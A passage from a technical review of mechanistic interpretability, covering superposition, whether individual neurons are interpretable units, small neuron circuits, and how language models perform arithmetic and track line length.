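
### Three features in two dimensions

The standard account of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, although researchers had suggested the idea earlier. A case with three features and two dimensions shows how it works. Spread the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

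$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The network stores $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$ and reads feature $j$ back by taking the inner product of $h$ with $w_j$. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so

$$w_j \cdot h = x_j - 0.5\sum_{i \neq j} x_i.$$

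The second term is *interference* from the other features. The network then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The table shows the results when each active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

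When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the reading is perfect. When two are active, both are read at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel completely.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third, which costs a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active, or $p$ on average. The overlapping arrangement costs 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which comes to

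$$0.5 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3.$$

If each feature is active 5% of the time, the average error is about 0.004 when features overlap and 0.05 when the network drops one instead, which is roughly 13 times larger. If each is active half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so dropping a feature works better. Superposition therefore reduces error when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

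In this example, the first coordinate of $h$ responds to all three features and the second to two of them. Both look polysemantic, and no rotation can give each of the three features its own axis. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that superposition can arise during training when the useful features are sparse. Superposition is therefore a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons in large models, but the toy results don't show where in those models it occurs.

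### Why neurons differ from the residual stream

Superposition is more likely in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream's 4,096 dimensions have to carry the outputs of all 458,752 neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained model. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. Only this last argument rests on a measurement, and it assumes that the method found all the parts.

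Neurons are also better candidates for meaningful units than the coordinates of the residual stream. A researcher could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with the same outputs, apart from some details of the rescaling step. So in theory no coordinate is special, though Caples and Neuhaus discuss how some are unexpectedly large in practice, possibly because of the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

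The same trick fails for neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1) have activations (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes are a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture singles them out, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with them, though they may not.

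### The argument for abandoning neurons

The usual case against neurons has four steps:

1. Neurons respond to several unrelated things.
2. A researcher therefore can't tell a neuron's role from what activates it.
3. Circuits made of neurons are therefore unreadable, or too large to be useful.
4. Researchers therefore need other units, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder learns.

Early measurements supported the claim that neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls two projects from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

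Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that researchers misread much of this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now believes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He and Chris Olah also found a circuit in the same image model, InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, which would require later neurons to recover the car feature from the mixture, but Cammarata now reports that no later neurons do this.

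He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, whereas 99–100% were in the improved version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons forces networks to pack unrelated features together, these versions should have had the most mixed neurons, but they did not.

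This counts against superposition in that image model. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier architectural change that raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35% to 60% and may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find. The same could be true of Cammarata's improved networks.

Cammarata proposes that a language-model neuron's apparently unrelated responses often grow out of one another during training, a process he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These responses share a history, but someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

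Cammarata's main figure for language models concerns neuron *poles*. Many recent models use gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's activation is a product,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Such an activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

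He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single function. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Because researchers must judge which activations are "unrelated", the 2023 and 2026 figures are hard to compare, and neither establishes how polysemantic neurons are. The newer evidence does make it doubtful that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures.

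### Reading a neuron by what it does

Even a neuron that fires on very different texts may have one simple effect, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The name doesn't appear in an automated description of what activates the neuron.

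This neuron supports the second step of the argument, since the texts that activate it are a poor guide to its role. But it also shows that a researcher can find that role by looking at the neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have more than one role across different texts, because its positive and negative poles push the stream in opposite directions. It could promote one concept in one text and something quite different in another.

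Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) combine both sides in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. For a given neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They group these small circuits by similarity and call each group a *mode* of the neuron. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

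Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found few modes even in those.

They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

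- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- **Writing inputs.** A model used the description to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

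The simulation result is the most informative because it tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that the rest of the model uses. Detection is an easy test when the contrast is random text, because a description that mentions only Colorado would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the neuron responds to mountain states in general. Writing a text that strongly activates the neuron shows that the description covers one thing the neuron responds to, but there may be others.

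The number of modes also depends on the method used to group the circuits, and that method could produce tidy groups from almost anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They point out that many interpretability methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations for networks with random weights. One safeguard is to run the same analysis on random directions, each of which mixes many neurons. If random directions have modes just as clean, the neuron axes are not special. Tigges and colleagues include such baselines in their study.

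### Small circuits of neurons

Researchers can more easily test whether circuits of neurons must be large, because they can count the neurons in a circuit. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features often used the MLP block's *output*, which the final matrix $W_2$ (the *down-projection*) produces by mapping the neurons' activations back into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix.

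In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron that fires adds a vector with 4,096 entries, most of them nonzero, to the residual stream. A circuit can represent this with one node if its units are neurons, but may need thousands if its units are output coordinates. The activations before $W_2$ also have a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The corrupted prompt makes the subject singular. They used four sentence types, with 300 pairs of prompts for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

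They closed that remaining gap with a different ranking method, RelP. Gradients can misjudge neurons just as they can misjudge edges. For instance, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ has its minimum, about −0.28, at $z \approx -1.28$. The gradient there is 0, which suggests that the input contributes nothing, although it produces the entire output of −0.28. RelP avoids this by replacing the model with a linear version that gives the same output on the prompt in question:

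1. Run the original and corrupted prompts and record the activation of every neuron $v$ in both, $v(x)$ and $v(x')$.
2. On the original prompt, treat certain quantities as constants: the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and $\sigma(z)$ in the SiLU. At $z = -1.28$, the SiLU becomes multiplication by about 0.22, so the input now receives credit for the whole output.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together. If $3 \times 2 = 6$, gradients would credit each factor with 6, or 12 in total. Halving gives each a credit of 3.
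4. Make one backward pass through this linear model to get the gradient of the logit difference $m$ with respect to every neuron.
5. Score each neuron by

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v},$$

average the scores over all the pairs, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

Arora and colleagues use the linear model only to choose the neurons. To test the circuit, they return to the original model and replace every neuron outside the circuit with its average value. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and were about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

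A small circuit might result only from how the method ranks neurons. In a comment on *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a reader objects that ranking units by their change in activation times their gradient would find a small, influential set even if the neurons were random. RelP ranks neurons by a product of this kind. But when Arora and colleagues ranked MLP outputs by comparable methods, the circuits were much larger, so ranking alone doesn't guarantee a small circuit. Comparing against randomly rotated neurons would be a cleaner test because it would keep the number of units the same.

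The task is also narrow. The averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only have to carry what distinguishes singular from plural. The attention heads also keep working, because the circuit's nodes are all MLP neurons. By contrast, Hong and colleagues' circuit for logic problems left every MLP block intact.

The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Nobody can read a diagram that large, and they acknowledge that even a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Neuron circuits can therefore be hard to read even when they are as compact as circuits built from learned features.

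### How many neurons a model needs at once

To measure sparsity across general text, Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at every token. The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this figure leaves out one expert that is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate anything in that expert. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed for the same rise in loss down to 12%.

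inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, always allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose about twentyfold.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
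| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues asked which neurons make the difference between "have" and "has", whereas inneratom-ai asked how many a model needs to predict text in general. But the larger numbers are the relevant ones for understanding everything a model does, and they grow with the model.

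Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also appear more selective than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons respond to few distinct tokens largely because the router has already sorted the tokens. When an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens in place of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

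### Whether other units are still necessary

Neurons have a clear advantage over learned features because they belong to the original model and need no extra training. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, so circuits built from its features include error terms that nobody can interpret.

Neurons are also useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons' output vectors to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

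Several researchers think Cammarata's conclusions go too far, according to Media Monitor's summary. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook significantly. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

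That last concession matters for circuits because if a model represents "subtraction" by a pattern across 50 neurons, each with a clear meaning of its own, good descriptions of all 50 may still not reveal the operation. The evidence therefore weakens the argument for abandoning neurons as units, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient.

### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Little of this work tests reasoning. Subject–verb agreement doesn't require any, but Arora and colleagues also used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Changing the strength of a single neuron associated with naming capitals made the model answer most of the questions with the state instead of its capital. This shows that one neuron can control a step in a chain of reasoning, but these steps only require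 the model to recall facts, not to infer an operation from a story or calculate anything.

The sparsity results are hard to extend to reasoning because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on a calculation, so a model could lose much of its arithmetic ability with only a small rise in loss. In their sparsity analysis, Tigges and colleagues also examine restoring reasoning with activations they call double-negative, which suggests that keeping only the strongest activations somewhat impairs reasoning.

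The best neuron-level evidence for arithmetic is still Naganna and colleagues' finding that copying a shared set of neurons corrects failed additions and subtractions, whatever the format. Those neurons belong to the computation stage. The abstraction stage is harder to study neuron by neuron because many of its known components are attention heads.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing neuron descriptions on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on strings of random words. The ABA and ABB prompts that Yang and colleagues used meet both conditions. A neuron description based on ordinary text would help with them only if it captured something about the pattern itself.

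## Representations and computations spread over many parts

Suppose a model stores the last digit $d$ of a number in the activations of two neurons:

$$n_1 = \cos\frac{2\pi d}{10}, \qquad n_2 = \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}.$$

The first neuron has the same activation for 3 and 7 (about −0.31), and the second has the same activation for 3 and 2 (about 0.95), so identifying the digit requires both. This is a *distributed representation*, in which a pattern across several units carries information that no single unit holds.

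The digit is distributed over these two neurons but is not in superposition, because they store nothing else. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the first feature was in superposition without being distributed, because it lay entirely on one coordinate that the other two features also used. Researchers have to separate features that share units when there is superposition, and find all the units that represent a feature when it is distributed.

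A model can spread out its information, or the work it does on that information, in several ways:

- *Over neurons.* Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that Llama-3 8B needs about 200 neurons in each of its later MLP blocks to do simple arithmetic.
- *Over layers.* Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, builds up its representation of a sum gradually in MLP blocks 14–18.
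- *Over token positions.* Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The model keeps the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens and the length of the current line at the current token.
- *Over parallel pathways.* When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit.

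Testing one part at a time can mislead researchers when a representation or computation is spread over several neurons, layers or token positions. Removing a single neuron may barely change the answer, patching one layer may copy a half-finished result, and patching one position may transfer only one of the two quantities that the model compares.

### Adding with a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic prompts show the computation stage at its simplest, because they state the operation and contain no story to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used patching to find the components that affect the answer. In Llama-3 8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP blocks produce the answer. These components had an average faithfulness of 0.96. A linear probe could recover the answer only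 at the last position from layer 16 onwards, close to where Cheng and colleagues saw computation begin in word problems.

The researchers then ranked the neurons inside those blocks. The top 200 per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many responded to simple numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The table shows how such a neuron could help produce 158, the answer to 226 − 68. The other two neurons in the table are invented, and each adds 1 to the logits of the results it raises.

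| Neuron favours results | 148 | 158 | 168 | 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ending in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Together, the neurons give 158 the highest total, although none of them computes it. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a *bag of heuristics* and contrast it with both a general algorithm and memorising every answer.

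To test the idea, the researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into types of heuristic, then removed one type at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 points on problems to which the removed heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The model kept most of its accuracy because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply.

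The mechanism also suggests why the model makes mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, but together these neurons raised the logit of the correct answer slightly less.

The labels describe the neurons more loosely than the word "heuristic" implies. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types by inspecting activation patterns, and assigned a neuron to a type if its pattern overlapped with the type's by more than 60%. A neuron labelled "results ending in 8" may therefore follow a smoother pattern that the label only approximates.

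### Adding by turning a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the representation of numbers instead of from neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and modelled the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top,$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and $B(a)$ lists nine values: $a$ itself, and $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period places the number on a circle. Together with the straight line for $a$, the circles make a generalised helix.

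To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

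The largest circle and the line would be enough if they were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the period-10 circle, so the last digit can be read much more reliably there.

The main evidence comes from patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the state at that number's token with the helix's prediction for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state, 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on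 integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that the model's representation of numbers has some structure the helix misses.

Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, carry the two helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19–27 convert it into logits. What happens inside blocks 14–18 is still unknown. Adding angles requires products, since

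$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model computes them. They know what the blocks receive and what they produce, but not how they get from one to the other. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama-3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### Adding along parallel paths

An attribution graph (a map of the learned features active on one prompt) gives a third account of 36 + 59, showing two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

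Interventions show that the paths are partly separate. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, changing only the last digit. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than a number ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does.

The last-digit path uses features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, as an intermediate step. There is a mathematical reason why some such step is necessary. Suppose a unit is active when its input

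$$z(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) + c$$

is positive, where $f$ and $g$ are the contributions of the two numbers. Then

$$z(1,4) + z(2,3) = z(1,3) + z(2,4).$$

If a unit adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A unit that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect only sums of 5. The model has to combine several units to do that. The gated neurons in Llama models multiply two such totals, so this limit does not apply to them.

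### How far the accounts agree

A neuron that favours results ending in 8 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. Its activation also repeats every ten numbers, so describing it as a unit that works with the period-10 circle fits equally well. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same kind of arithmetic, and the magnitude path roughly corresponds to the line and the largest circle. The three accounts largely describe the same process, one in terms of neurons, one in terms of geometry and one in terms of learned features.

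*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) finds that Llama-3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The paper identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the MLP block, that the model uses for ordinary sums as well as sums of months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum modulo a different period. Each neuron's activations follow a particular period, and the neuron writes to the directions for that same period. A single neuron can therefore follow a simple pattern while its cluster as a whole computes the sum modulo that period.

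Some differences remain. The activation of a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not repeat at short intervals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that start with particular digits, which a few waves cannot describe well. The word "algorithm" is also in dispute. A perfect clock would add any two numbers equally well, but GPT-J gets about a fifth of these sums wrong. Either noisy circles or patchy heuristics could explain these errors.

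Small models can have tidier mechanisms. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small transformer that uses a single MLP block to do modular addition, in which a sum is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number. The inputs to the block's neurons match a sum of cosines almost perfectly. The small multiplication model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) explicitly represents the number carried from one column to the next. According to the paper, large pretrained models differ because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

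Large models may still keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, their internal states cluster by the next digit to be written and, within each cluster, by the incoming carry. The states therefore contain information about the carry, but either a column-by-column method or a collection of heuristics could produce this pattern.

### Curved features

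The circles and the helix are features that cannot be represented along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues found another such feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how the model builds and uses it. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to count the characters since the last newline, compare the count with the width, and check whether the next word fits.

When the researchers averaged the residual stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe can still predict the count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Moving the residual stream along the curve at the end of a prompt changed whether the model inserted a line break.

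The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing all the counts on a straight line. On a straight line, either the vectors for large counts would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be squeezed together. Bending the line keeps the vectors at a similar length and the neighbours distinguishable.

Curvature also makes comparison easier. In a simplified version with one circle, the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ are both angles. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed offset $\delta$ and compute the score

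$$\cos\frac{2\pi(k - i - \delta)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of positions on the circle. The score is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. On a straight line, the head could only multiply $i$ by $k$, which gives a number that keeps growing and never peaks at the end of the line.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attention heads track how many characters remain in a line, each with a different offset. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model needs the sum of the heads to tell the two cases apart. Several heads also produce the character count together. Five heads in the first layer each write nearly along a straight line, and only their sum is curved. This sum predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

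Ten learned features describe the same curve piece by piece, each active over its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but say that the features impose a "complexity tax" by splitting one curve and a rotation into many small parts with many connections. They also say they needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempts with probes and patching failed, partly because they did not expect the line width to be represented only at newline tokens. Finding the curve was also easier because a count is a known quantity that one can vary systematically, while the possible plans for a word problem have no equally obvious scale.

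### Facts in the wrong layer

Even a clean representation helps little if it appears where the next step cannot use it. To answer the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to form "Texas" internally and then retrieve that state's capital.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only 95% of the facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact came from this 95%, even if the first did not. It consistently failed when the second fact came from the other 5%, although it knew both facts.

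The model completed the first step, and the logit lens showed the intermediate entity ("Texas" in the example) by layer 5. When researchers replaced its representation with one from a different fact about the same entity, the trained model still gave the right answer. The failure came from the upper layers. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. A linear map could predict the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly. So the upper layers had never learned to apply the rarer facts to an entity that arrives as an intermediate result.

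The model could recall the capital of Texas when the prompt contained the word "Texas", but not when it had inferred "Texas" itself. A researcher who located the fact in the lower layers could easily predict, wrongly, that the model would answer the two-step question correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the same weights processed both words and intermediate results. Accuracy on questions with a rare second fact rose to 97% when the first fact was common and to 84% when both were rare. With facts in natural language, accuracy was 79% and 66%. This supports their diagnosis, though sharing weights also changes the model in other ways. It is also unclear how often large pretrained models have this problem, since they are trained on many facts in a wide range of contexts and may store them at several depths.

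### Searching for a variable in a subspace

If a variable is spread over many neurons, swapping neurons one by one between two runs will not test it properly. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) instead learns which directions to swap. Feucht and colleagues used it to find where Llama-3.1 8B holds the starting month. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the proposed algorithm (the starting month), a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$.
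2. Take a base prompt, "two months after April", and a source prompt, "six months after October". Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be their states at the chosen place.
3. Replace the base state with

$$h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b),$$

where $R$ is a matrix with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1. This swaps the part of the state that lies in the subspace spanned by $R$ and leaves the rest alone.

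4. Work out what the algorithm predicts. With October in place of April, the answer is December.
5. Adjust $R$, but not the model, to make December more likely. Repeat over many pairs of prompts, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

With two neurons and one direction $R = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, a swap from the source state $h_s = (5,5)$ changes the base state $h_b = (3,1)$ to $(6,4)$. The swap replaces the sum of the two activations, which depends on both neurons, so the sum is now 10, as in the source. Their difference is still 2, as in the base.

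Feucht and colleagues found that, out of 4,096 dimensions, months and weekdays each used a subspace of 8, while hours and ordinary sums each used 16. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month with more than 95% accuracy. Just after the block, the accuracy of that swap dropped by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the resulting month. The same change occurs at the same place for all four tasks, which is good evidence that the block combines the inputs.

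The method also shows that Llama-3.1 8B does not add months by moving round a circle, although it represents months on one. A circle for the resulting month appears at the last position only in layers 22–25, after the model has computed the sum.

### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS as Feucht and colleagues used it can find only flat subspaces, but some features are curved. A more flexible version transforms the state with an invertible function, swaps a few of the new coordinates, and transforms the state back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is uninformative without limits on the function. Under fairly mild assumptions, one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

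The main assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify each input from its hidden state, compute the algorithm's answer, and output a new state that makes the network give that answer. The map does the computation, and the network only needs to be able to produce every possible answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used the two-name IOI task and an algorithm whose single intermediate variable is the order of the names. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model did.

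One option is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that the model stores its variables in flat subspaces, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the restriction is not a complete safeguard. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and have no principled rule for trading a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

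Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs is more promising, because it should distinguish a map that captures a variable the model uses from one that has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

Feucht and colleagues trained the subspaces for sums and for months separately, then patched between the two tasks. Copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly. Copying the state from "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. When the model had got a month question wrong, patching still produced the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") in 63% of cases. The training didn't reward any of these results, so it is hard to see how the maps could have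 produced them on their own.

### A circuit without a small subgraph

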